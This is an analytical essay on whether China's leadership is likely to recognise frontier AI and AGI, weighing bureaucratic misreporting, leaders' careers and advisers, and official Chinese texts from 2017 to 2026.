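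Historians have also tried to measure what made officials exaggerate. In a 2011 article, James Kung and Shuo Chen blamed ambition, reporting that provinces whose leaders still hoped for full membership of the party's Central Committee took more grain from farmers. That article is no longer safe to rely on, because the editors of the American Political Science Review warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that possible errors make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. Kung retested the idea with a different statistical method in *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014) and still concluded that careers mattered.

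*The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) puts more weight on fear. Just before the Great Leap, the party had punished nearly half a million people as "rightists", many of them for criticizing its policies. He and Wu collected victim counts for about 1,400 counties from local histories, which often omit such numbers, and searched the *People's Daily* for reports of record harvests. Their estimates imply that a county with 226 victims was about two percentage points more likely to announce a record in a given year than one with 55. This effect is small and barely distinguishable from chance. The same difference in victims made the state 11 points more likely to leave farmers with less than a subsistence ration, and the evidence for this effect is much stronger.

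### Complaints that officials kept to themselves

Missing reports are harder for an inspector to catch than false numbers. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) measures omission using leaked emails from the propaganda department of one Chinese prefecture, the level of government below a province. Between January and November 2014, the department's staff recorded 1,412 complaints that people had posted online and passed 590 of them on to the province.

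| Subject of the complaint | Recorded | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in counties with ties to the prefecture's leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| Everything else, such as pollution and schools | about 1,010 | about 430 | 43% |

The department protected its own bosses and, to a lesser extent, the counties where they had been born or worked. It was, if anything, slightly more likely than usual to report everyone else's wrongdoing. After Pan and Chen controlled for other differences between the complaints, accusing the prefecture still lowered a complaint's chance of being passed on by 21 percentage points.

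How far a warning gets may depend less on how many offices it passes through than on whether one of them is to blame. In Pan and Chen's data, offices passed on news that incriminated them at about half the normal rate, but passed on news of somebody else's failure as readily as any other news. This suggests that the earlier five-office example was wrong to treat every office as equally likely to stop a warning.

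The emails cover one prefecture and one channel, and the province may have learned more by telephone. Nobody can prove that the emails are genuine, though Pan and Chen think such a large and complicated archive would be very hard to forge. Most of the posts stayed online, where provincial officials could have read them. Omission is hard to punish because the complaints the province did receive reflected real grievances, so checking them one by one would have revealed nothing wrong.

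### Trials in favorable places

China's ministries also learn by trying a policy in a few places before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 of these trials from 1980 to 2020. More than 80 percent were in places already doing better economically than the rest. During the trials, local governments spent almost 5 percent more on the policy area being tested, and the extra spending stopped when the policy went national.

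Wang and Yang find that Beijing only partly allowed for these two problems. Their best evidence comes from trials during which local governments received unexpected income from land sales. The income had nothing to do with the merits of the policies, but Beijing was significantly more likely to extend those policies to the whole country. In the published version, Wang and Yang (2025) call the central government "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting the results.

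The central government may sometimes extend a policy for reasons other than its results, such as a powerful minister's support. Choosing rich areas can also be sensible when poorer ones lack the staff to run a trial, although Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to officials' career incentives and patronage. Unlike the provincial GDP figures, a trial can mislead the central government even when no one falsifies data. China's science ministry named Beijing and Shanghai among its first AI pilot zones in 2019, and few other cities have as many engineers. A leader who judged AI by its success there would expect too much from it elsewhere.

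### Channels around the bureaucracy

Researchers who look for distortion tend to find it. Martin Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) instead examines how regimes gather information, using evidence from several communist regimes and nearly 100 interviews. He argues that single-party regimes last longer than other autocracies partly because they built confidential channels for learning about discontent. The secret police, the party organization and journalists writing only for officials reported separately, and citizens sent in complaints. A leader could compare these accounts, which Saddam Hussein couldn't do with his nuclear program.

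Dimitrov's archival evidence is a serious objection to the view that dictators are simply ignorant. But archives are better evidence that someone wrote a report than that the leader believed it, and the communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 despite their informers. Dimitrov also focuses mainly on public discontent, which these regimes watched far more closely than foreign technology.

In China, journalists at Xinhua, the state news agency, write internal reference reports (*neican*) that only officials may read. Researchers at universities and think tanks send in similar reports. A leader who wants action on a report writes an instruction (*pishi*) on it, and the responsible office must respond. The political scientist Wen-Hsuan Tsai described this system in 2015 as a distinct model of policymaking. It lets a scientist bypass several ministries, as the 1986 letter to Deng did,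 and would suit a short warning about frontier AI.

Internal reports have their own bias, however. Chinese universities reward scholars whose reports draw an instruction from a leader, which gives scholars a reason to write what they know the leader likes. Outsiders also tend to hear about the reports that leaders acted on, so nobody knows how many went unread. Xinhua was already producing internal reports during the Great Leap famine, yet in late 1960 Mao still resorted to sending his bodyguards to their home villages to tell him what they saw.

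Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) helps explain when extra channels work. Jost compared the national security institutions of many countries and studied decisions in China, India, Pakistan and the United States in more detail. He finds that leaders are less likely to miscalculate in international crises when their agencies can reach them directly and see one another's information, because each agency can then challenge the others. This arrangement also makes the agencies more dangerous to the leader, so leaders who feel threatened shut them out or keep them apart. Since leaders choose these arrangements, some of the difference in miscalculation may come from the kind of leader who prefers to work alone rather than from the institutions.

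AI policy develops over years, which leaves more time to correct mistakes than in a crisis that may be over in weeks, but Jost's question still applies. If the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the security services each brief Xi on AI but never see one another's figures, he has no good way to choose among their reports.

### Which facts about AI are easy to falsify

In all of these studies, officials distorted information that affected their own standing, and they did it most where nobody else kept a record. Facts about AI vary greatly in how much they affect officials' standing and in whether anyone else records them. The table includes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

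| Fact | How a leader's staff could check it | Easy to falsify? |
|---|---|---|
| What a released American model can do | Use it, or read foreign test results | No |
| What a Chinese open-weight model can do | Run it beside a foreign rival | No, though companies can train models to do well on known tests |
| What an unreleased foreign model can do | Spying or inference | Yes, in either direction |
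| How well a Chinese chip trains large models | Have independent engineers run a long job on thousands of them | Fairly easy |
| How many chips a subsidized data center holds | Send an inspector | Fairly hard |
| How much useful work the center does | Compare its logs, power bills and paying customers | Yes |

What a publicly available model can do is hard for a government to misreport, as is the foreign trade in Martinez's data, because people outside the government have their own records. Once thousands of Chinese programmers have noticed that an American model has become much better at writing software, no ministry can hide it for long.

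Domestic chips are easier to lie about. In 2003 Chen Jin, a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presented a signal-processing chip called Hanxin as a Chinese breakthrough, and a panel of experts approved it. He had taken Motorola chips and had the markings removed. An anonymous post on a university message board exposed the fraud in 2006. It would be harder to repeat now that companies such as Alibaba can test a chip in their own data centers. But a state laboratory can still choose which results to report to its superiors, as the prefecture's propaganda department chose which complaints to pass on.

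Subsidized data centers most resemble the kind of public investment that autocracies overstate. A local official gets credit for opening one and can truthfully report the number of chips inside, whether or not anyone uses them. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review*, citing Chinese media, reported that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources were idle. That July, Reuters reported industry estimates that centers were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. These are rough figures from insiders rather than audits, and some centers must have been much busier than others.

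News of the idle centers did reach Xi, who publicly asked the same month whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He could ask because journalists and companies were discussing the glut openly. As with the provincial GDP figures, the filter delayed the information more than it blocked it, and local governments had already spent the money by the time Xi spoke.

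Even an accurate report of idle centers can mislead a leader about frontier AI. Many of the centers held older or mismatched chips in groups too small to train a leading model, so Chinese companies could be short of good chips while thousands of poor ones sat unused. A leader who sees only the national total of chips may miss this shortage and decide that the country has enough compute. Hearing only about the idle chips may lead a leader to decide that it has too much.

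Power bills are a good check on whether AI chips are being used, as Li Keqiang's use of electricity data suggests, because an idle chip uses far less electricity than a busy one. But once local officials learned that Beijing was checking the bills, they could keep the chips busy with useless calculations.

For a forecast about China, the probability that accurate news of a released American model reaches Xi within a year should be higher than the 0.8 in the opening example, perhaps 0.95. For news that a favored domestic chip or state laboratory is failing, 0.5 seems closer. Both numbers are guesses, and the second relies heavily on one prefecture's emails. Recognition depends mostly on the first kind of news, so misreporting is a weak reason to expect Xi to overlook frontier AI, though a better reason to expect him to underestimate how hard it would be to catch up.

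## What leaders already believe about technology, and who advises them

News of a powerful American model probably reaches Xi intact. Whether he concludes that such models could soon decide national power depends on what he already believes about technology and on who explains the news to him. Careers and guest lists give outsiders some evidence about both.

### How much one leader matters

Studying a leader's career is worthwhile only if leaders make a difference. That is hard to test, because countries often change leaders when the economy is in trouble, and growth might have changed anyway. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of illness or accident between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before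 and after.

Jones and Olken found that growth changed after a change of leader by more than its ordinary ups and downs would explain. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five-sixths of the others) adds 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. The estimate is 2.1 points in autocracies, and they found no effect in democracies.

It is less clear that this applies to China, because the effect appeared in autocracies without political parties but not in those with them. Yet one of the paper's most striking examples is Mao, under whom China's growth averaged 1.7 percent a year, compared with 5.9 percent afterwards. The 57 deaths leave few cases in each subgroup, so the missing effect in party regimes is weak evidence that it doesn't matter who runs China.

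The method also doesn't measure what any particular leader contributed. Yearly growth in these countries had a standard deviation of 6 points, so chance would typically move a five-year average by about 2.7 points, more than the estimated effect of a better autocrat. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero, with autocrats no more likely than democrats to be among those few. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a different test and found significant effects of political leaders, particularly outside democracies. Autocrats probably do differ in ways that matter, but their countries' growth rates are a poor way to tell which of them made a difference.

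A nuclear weapons program resembles a frontier AI program more closely than economic growth does. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) recorded which of 1,322 leaders had taken part in a rebellion before coming to power. They expected former rebels to value independence, distrust allies' promises and tolerate risk, which would make the bomb more attractive. After adjusting for alliances, wealth, neighbors and other factors, they estimated that a former rebel had a nearly 25 percent chance of pursuing the bomb each year, compared with about 4 percent for other leaders.

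Those percentages make bomb programs look more common than they were, because the calculation assumes a leader who has not yet spent any years in office without one. In the unadjusted data for the 1980s, former rebels were pursuing the bomb in 8.4 percent of their years in power and other leaders in 2.2 percent. The difference is still large, but a forecaster who predicted every year that a former rebel was not pursuing the bomb would have been right more than nine times in ten.

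The relationship held when Fuhrmann and Horowitz compared leaders of the same country, though they caution that rebels don't come to power at random. Xi, who was born four years after the Communists won China's civil war, has no rebel experience. But they also found that leaders became less likely to start a bomb program the longer they had governed without one, and this may apply to him. Xi took over in 2012, but he had little to decide about language models until ChatGPT appeared ten years later, so it isn't obvious which year to count from.

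There is less evidence about officials' education. When a Chinese city gets a party secretary from a city that exports a lot of some product, its own comparative advantage in that industry rises by up to 3.5 percent a year. The effect is stronger for secretaries who studied engineering, law or political science, so knowing an industry may matter more than having a technical degree.

### Rockets, factories and the "real economy"

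China's last three leaders, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping, all studied engineering, though Xi later turned to management and law, as Issues in Science and Technology's *The Benefits of Technocracy in China* points out. China-US Focus counts someone as a technocrat only if they have had technical training, a technical job and a leadership post. Xi doesn't qualify, because after studying chemical engineering he went to work as a secretary to a senior military official. Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the party's science commission, qualifies because he spent the first 17 years of his career at a materials research institute in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang studied agricultural mechanization and rose as an administrator in coastal provinces. He was running Shanghai when Tesla built its factory there.

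The Politburo that took office in 2022 included Ma Xingrui and Yuan Jiajun, who had both managed parts of the space program, and Zhang Guoqing, who had run a large arms manufacturer. South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party looks to science cadres to help push back* counts 29 members of the national science and engineering academies on that year's 205-member Central Committee, up from 25 in 2017. Provinces have also been getting more technical leaders. When Huang Qiang, who helped design a stealth fighter, became party chief of Jilin province, the South China Morning Post listed such officials' fields as rocket science, nuclear power and environmental protection. Few if any of the officials in these groups have worked on language models.

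China's leaders also share a national memory of technological success. "Two bombs, one satellite" is the Chinese name for the programs that produced nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and, in 1970, China's first satellite. The four scientists whose letter led to the 863 program had all worked on these programs. According to ChinaTalk, Xi invokes this style of mobilization in general terms but has not applied it to AGI.

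Chinese leaders also favor the "real economy", a party term for producing goods and services rather than speculating financially. At a meeting with economists and executives in July 2026, Li Qiang asked companies to keep strengthening it, according to Xinhua's *李强主持召开经济形势专家和企业家座谈会* (2026). He listed AI among several new technologies to apply commercially on a large scale.

### Why robots and chips might come first

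Managers of rocket programs and factories judge progress by things they can test, such as a launch or a production line's output. They can judge car-assembly robots and chips the same way, and making chips also reduces China's dependence on foreign suppliers. A language model produces text and software, whose effect on national power is harder to see. Officials can also do much to advance technologies they know. Wan Gang, who came from the car industry and became science minister in 2007, got much of the credit for China's early support for electric vehicles.

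Xi's meeting with private companies in February 2025 fits this account. ChinaTalk's skeptic noted that the most prestigious seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. Six executives spoke, including the heads of a chip designer and the robot maker Unitree. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended but was not among the speakers, despite his company's sudden fame.

The same careers could also make leaders more receptive to frontier AI. MacroPolo (2022) describes technocrats as people who believe that science and technology move society forward. Someone who has managed a space program is also used to expensive, uncertain projects. The "Two bombs, one satellite" program concentrated a poor country's resources on technologies that its rivals already had. An engineering career may therefore raise a leader's expectations of technology in general but lower his expectations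 of software.

Experts who analyzed Xi's April 2025 study session on AI for Webster and Loke's *Forum* also disagreed about the leadership's view. Kristy Loke thought China saw the competition with the United States as one it could win by adopting AI widely, without racing to AGI. Paul Triolo thought the leadership probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. Johanna Costigan found policymakers "tacitly supportive" of AGI as long as it was useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

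Chinese leaders' preference for factories may also have little to do with their careers. China has the world's largest manufacturing sector and a shortage of advanced chips, so a leader without an engineering background might make the same choice. If advanced chips became plentiful and the leadership still favored robots, careers would be a more plausible explanation. Until then, the engineering backgrounds justify only a small adjustment to a forecast.

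### The scientists who have briefed them

Gao Wen, a computer scientist known for his work on video compression, lectured at the Politburo's first study session on AI in October 2018. He directs Pengcheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen. In February 2025 he wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI" and called it a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Of the two lecturers, he has come closer to saying publicly that something like AGI is on the way, though "transitional phase" doesn't specify when. He also has an interest in leaders believing this, since his laboratory runs one of the country's large AI computing systems and would be a natural place to put more chips.

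Zheng Nanning lectured at the second session, in April 2025. Helen Toner, another contributor to the forum, described him as an "old-school" researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition. She took his selection as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in language models or AGI, though she allowed that this might only be the impression it wanted to give outsiders.

Zheng's specialty is weak evidence about whether Xi was worried about AGI. Language models came to dominate the field only around 2020, so almost anyone senior enough to lecture the Politburo would have built his reputation on other work. The party would probably have chosen someone like Zheng either way. Two other contributors, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI, thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session covered risks from the most advanced systems.

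Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, has given the clearest public warning of any adviser. In May 2024 he joined the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in arguing that governments should take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next. Xi sent Yao a letter of praise the following month. The letter marked Yao's 20 years of teaching in China, so it is evidence that Xi respects him and possibly that Yao has access to Xi, but it is not evidence that Xi shares his timeline.

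### Laboratories with another route to AGI

Some advisers want the leadership to take AGI seriously but doubt that larger language models will produce it. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two groups of state-funded laboratories that are testing alternatives in Wuhan.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads one group and works with Huawei. Its model, Zidong Taichu, handles several kinds of data and is meant to keep developing as companies and public services use it. In September 2024 the computing center that hosts the model had a capacity of 400 petaflops, or 400 million billion calculations a second. If that figure uses the usual rating for AI chips, it matches the capacity of about 400 Nvidia H100s, a tiny fraction of a large American cluster.

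Zhu Songchun, who taught at UCLA before returning to China, is the leading figure in the second group. He directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and promotes an approach called "small data, big tasks". He believes real general intelligence requires embodiment, meaning that a system learns by acting in the world or a close simulation of it, guided by values its designers have given it. Language models, by contrast, learn mostly from a fixed collection of text.

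Zhu's Wuhan institute has built a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society that a colleague says contains millions of people. Officials could use it to test policies, track crowd movements and get early warning of trouble. A government might want such a system for social control even if it never led to AGI. Chinese laboratories are also studying brain-inspired AI.

Hannas and colleagues regard this work as part of a national effort to reach AGI. But much of their evidence comes from announcements by the institutes and their partners, and those announcements also promote the projects to the officials who fund them. ChinaTalk's skeptic was blunter about unconventional research programs in general, saying the field was "littered with the bones" of ideas that would have produced AGI if they had worked.

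These laboratories complicate the forecast because they give leaders a reason to believe in AGI without supporting frontier AI. In 2023 Zhu proposed to China's main political advisory body that the country treat AGI as a modern "two bombs, one satellite". A leader who accepted his argument might decide that AGI would be decisive and still spend little on large models, particularly if Zhu's route needed fewer of the chips that the United States restricts. Zhu may well be sincere, but his institute would benefit from that decision. Such advice is more likely than ignorance to leave Xi convinced that AGI matters but uninterested in large training runs.

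### What a founder's audience is worth

The founders of China's language-model companies say more about AGI than the scientists do, and several have now met the premier.

| Founder | Meetings | Stated view of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Li Qiang in January 2025, Xi in February 2025 | "Our destination is AGI" |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Li Qiang in January 2026 | Compares the road to AGI to the Long March |
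| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI | Li Qiang in April 2026 | "The only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" |

Executives can aim for AGI without predicting when it will arrive. Liang came closest to giving a date in a 2024 interview, when he said AGI might take two, five or ten years. Other executives are more skeptical, and Robin Li of the search company Baidu has said today's best AI is far from AGI.

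All of these executives run companies that need chips, licenses and the goodwill of regulators. They benefit if the leadership thinks AI is important, but much less if it decides that AI is too important to leave to them. When Yan met Li, MiniMax had been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange for ten days and earned more than 70 percent of its revenue abroad, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier*. Even if Yan expected AGI within two years, he had good reasons not to ask for a state program.

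Few of these meetings are designed to change a leader's mind, and most of the persuasion is aimed at the guests. The premier held the January meetings of 2025 and 2026 to collect comments on documents that his officials had already drafted. At the 2026 meeting, Yan was one of nine named speakers, along with a hospital president, a choreographer and a badminton player. Xi's 2025 meeting was the first high-level meeting of its kind in six years. Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) quotes an analyst who thought its messages included telling entrepreneurs to obey the law and serve national development.

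The outcomes of the meetings also suggest little influence. After Liang met Li, the government's 2025 work report repeated the previous year's "AI+" initiative and called for wide use of large models and for AI-enabled phones and computers. When Yang attended in April 2026, Li urged faster use of AI in manufacturing, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Premier Li Qiang urges faster adoption of industrial AI*. The official English account, Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs meeting on economic situation* (2026), does not mention frontier models. The July 2026 speakers appear to have included Li Jun, president of the supercomputer maker Sugon, and the founder of a supermarket chain, but nobody from the best-known model companies.

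An invitation doesn't guarantee lasting favor either. ChinaTalk's skeptic recalled that in 2013 Premier Li Keqiang invited Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, to exclusive meetings and praised his company for creating jobs. Alibaba later became a main target of the government's crackdown on technology companies.

Liang's meeting with Xi is only weak evidence that Xi has adopted Liang's view of AGI. DeepSeek was the most celebrated company in China that month, so Xi had reason to invite its founder whatever he thought of that view. Suppose the chance of an invitation was 95 percent if Xi had adopted Liang's view and 80 percent if he hadn't. An observer who had put the chance of adoption at 10 percent should then raise it to about 12 percent. An unpublicized meeting, or a second one on chips alone, would be stronger evidence, as would a decision soon after the meeting, like the one that followed Khrushchev's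 visit to the Leningrad laboratory.

Leaders also meet foreign executives. In October 2026, Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang met executives who sit on a Tsinghua University advisory board chaired by Apple's Tim Cook. He asked them to support a new international AI organization that China is promoting. According to Xinhua, they praised China's achievements in AI and said they remained committed to the Chinese market. Executives who depend on Chinese customers and factories are unlikely to tell a vice premier that he is neglecting an important technology.

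The published accounts don't include what individual guests advised. In the January 2026 account, the speakers collectively call the past year extraordinary and offer unspecified suggestions. AI isn't mentioned, but the account might have read the same even if Yan had told Li that AGI was two years away.

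## What China's leadership has said about AI

Outsiders can read what China's leadership publishes about AI, but they don't know what scientists and founders tell Xi in private. Taking these texts literally can be misleading, as it was in the Soviet Union, where the press mocked cybernetics while the government was building computers. Still, Chinese officials look to these texts for guidance, so a change in wording can affect policy whatever Xi privately believes.

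### How specialists weigh official language

How much weight a statement carries depends mostly on the speaker's rank. Xi's own words carry the most, followed by the "readouts" of Politburo meetings, short summaries published by Xinhua. State Council plans direct the ministries and provinces, but often leave them to work out the funding and details. Five-year plans are broader. The *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026), available in Chinese from NPC Observer, opens by describing the plan's purpose as stating the country's strategic intentions and setting the government's priorities. Paul Triolo, writing in DigiChina's forum on the plan, thinks five-year plans became high-level guidance long ago.

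Party publications rank lower. The *People's Daily* website labels commentary by type, such as "editorial" (社论), "staff commentator" (本报评论员) and Zhong Sheng (钟声), a pen name for articles on foreign affairs. An editorial gives the party's position, whereas a signed opinion piece mainly shows that the editors found it acceptable. *Qiushi*, the party's main journal of theory, also prints both Xi's speeches and essays by much less important people.

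Party documents reuse set phrases for years, so analysts look for new wording and then check whether it reappears. Xi called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" in 2018 and again in April 2025, and analysts learned little from the repetition. But Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, in Webster and Loke's forum, noticed that in 2025 he also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges", which was new for the Chinese leadership. The readout also had a whole paragraph on safety, while such texts usually have only a sentence or two.

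ChinaTalk's skeptic points out that when a major announcement is vague, party media tend to publish an explanation later. Analysts also consider a text's audience, because a speech to foreign guests may have a diplomatic purpose that a readout for officials lacks. Specialists who apply these rules of thumb to the same text still disagree.

### The texts from 2017 to 2025

The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. It used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general artificial intelligence) once, in a call for research on "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" (数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论).

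At the Politburo's first study session on AI, in October 2018, Xi described AI as a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. He urged scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" (无人区) of the frontier, but he did not mention AGI.

China's top leaders first used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. A Politburo readout stressed its development and an "innovation ecosystem" for it. Readouts of Politburo meetings led by Xi are among the most authoritative Chinese texts, but this one didn't define the term.

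In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI (占领先机、赢得优势). He asked for advances in basic theory, for chips and software under Chinese control, and for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Helen Toner observed in Webster and Loke's forum that the readout did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models. A readout is a summary, so the Politburo may still have discussed them.

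The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 is the most practical of these texts. It predicts a "revolutionary leap in productive forces", which is strong language from a Marxist party, and gives instructions for science, industry, consumption and government. Its milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 mostly concern adoption. By 2030, use of AI agents and "new-generation intelligent terminals" is supposed to exceed 90 percent. Particle.news' *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan With Economy-Wide Adoption Target* summarizes this as integrating AI into 90 percent of the economy. The target covers the use of products such as phones with good AI assistants and does not measure research progress.

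### The texts of 2026

At a study session on future technologies in general in January 2026, Xi warned about loss of control. He is not known to have applied the warning specifically to AI until July. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, mentions the January warning in DigiChina's forum on the World AI Conference.

China's legislature passed the new five-year plan in March. The plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics institute. It also uses the disputed term again, in the instruction to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" (探索通用人工智能发展路径), as Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates it. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center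 of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is true only if the phrase in the 2017 plan doesn't count as a mention of AGI.

An online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, criticizes a 140-page document for giving AGI less than half a sentence, and suggests that the document's drafters didn't understand what AGI means. They may instead have understood it and thought other things mattered more.

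The plan's wording supports that second explanation, since it calls on officials only to "explore" AGI. By contrast, Chorzempa found repeated calls to "accelerate" the development and spread of AI, and MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes a promise of "extraordinary measures" for AI, quantum technology and other fields.

The wording also closely resembles a 2023 Beijing city government policy, which called for "exploring new paths toward AGI" (探索通用人工智能新路径) through embodied and brain-inspired systems. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* quotes the policy. If the national drafters had the same paths in mind, they were encouraging work like Zhu Songchun's more than larger language models.

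Xi's July 17 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai carries more authority than any of these documents, because the words are his and the full text is public. In *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), he first lists AI after the steam engine, electricity and the internet, then asks how humans should get along with machines once they begin to think (当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处). Much of the rest is about growth and foreign aid, including the AI+ plan, open-source models and 5,000 training places for people from developing countries.

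Xi called for close attention to AI's "inherent and secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险), roughly those that arise inside AI systems and those that follow from their use. He wanted AI to remain under human control at all times, and said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly safeguards against loss of control (失控) must improve. He did not use *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence.

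In September China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Agreeing to talk requires little of either side, so the agreement is weak evidence of what Xi believes.

On November 16, *Qiushi* published an essay under the byline Qing Yuan (青原) on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Most of it concerns deepfakes, attacks on power and water systems, military accidents, inequality between countries and the weakness of international rules. But one sentence warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. In English, an intelligence explosion usually means a very rapid rise in ability as AI systems design better AI systems.

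According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some Chinese readers read the phrase more loosely as an "intelligence burst", and some may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

Xi met Trump three days after the essay came out. According to jacquesthibs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but the Chinese government's brief account gives few details. On November 27 *Qiushi*'s website reprinted much of the essay, including the sentence about human survival. The editors evidently did not consider that sentence a mistake, though a reprint by the same journal is weaker confirmation than if Xi or the Politburo had repeated it.

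### What *tongyong rengong zhineng* means

In 2023 the Politburo used the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, but *tongyong* can mean either "general" or "for general use", so the full term is ambiguous. ChatGPT already fit the second meaning at the time.

A couple of months after that meeting, a *People's Daily* article explained the term by contrasting general AI with specialized AI (专用人工智能), which uses a particular set of algorithms to do a particular task. ChinaTalk's skeptic concludes that the Politburo meant systems that can do several tasks, and notes that the article described general AI as still in its "early stages".

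*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026) uses the longer quotation to make the same argument, but the quotation is less favorable to the skeptic. The quoted article says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" (又称强人工智能) and can generalize as people do. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, later said the field was moving toward strong AI. But the article's example is a system that combines text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task, and leading models could do much of that within a year or so. The article seems to describe a system like ChatGPT in words that others use for AGI.

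Other official texts clearly use *tongyong* to mean "general-purpose". The industry ministry called for both "general large models and industry-specific large models" (通用大模型和行业专用大模型) at a meeting in June 2025. *Tongyong* here contrasts with models built for one industry, such as steelmaking. The *Qiushi* essay calls AI a general-purpose disruptive technology (通用颠覆性技术), even though it also warns about threats to human survival.

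Company founders tend to use *tongyong rengong zhineng* in the American sense. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, defines it as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and expects superintelligence (超级人工智能) to follow. That usage also appears in the party press. In January 2026, Peng Fei, a *People's Daily* staff commentator, interviewed the AI researcher Zeng Yi about superintelligence and mentioned *tongyong rengong zhineng* separately, as a topic people discuss enthusiastically.

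| Text | Issuer | Use of *tongyong rengong zhineng* |
|---|---|---|
| AI plan, July 2017 | State Council | Once, as a research topic |
| Study session, October 2018 | Politburo, with Xi speaking | None |
| Readout, spring 2023 | Politburo | Stresses its development |
| Study session, April 2025 | Politburo, with Xi speaking | None in the readout |
| AI+ plan, August 2025 | State Council | No direct reference, according to Chan |
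| Five-year plan, March 2026 | National legislature | Asks officials to explore paths for developing it |
| Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Xi | None |
| Essay, November 2026 | *Qiushi* | None |

The term probably meant general-purpose AI in 2023 and something closer to AGI in the 2026 plan. The plan mentions it right after multimodal models, agents and robots, which already existed, and officials would hardly need to explore "development paths" to a technology that millions of people were already using. Xinhua's translators also chose "artificial general intelligence", though that is the standard English equivalent and they may have used it without much thought. "Development paths" could also mean ways of improving existing systems, so the AGI reading remains uncertain.

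Xi didn't use the term in any of his three statements in the table. An analyst who judges statements mainly by the speaker's rank should therefore give the plan's phrase less weight than readers might infer from the argument over its translation.

### AGI as a central aim

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, makes the strongest case that AGI is already a top priority. It argues that "new-generation AI" in the 2017 plan included general intelligence from the start, and that Xi has therefore endorsed that goal whenever he has called for frontier breakthroughs. Local governments then tried out the policy. Beijing's city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan and co-hosted a general AI competition with more than 300 teams, and in April 2025 Shanghai named five subfields of AGI to pursue.

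Jamestown's best argument is that the AI+ plan, which skeptics treat as proof that the leadership prefers useful products to AGI, is also consistent with pursuing AGI. Products bring in revenue, data and public support, which a government aiming for AGI would also want. American companies, for example, sell chatbots while trying to build AGI.

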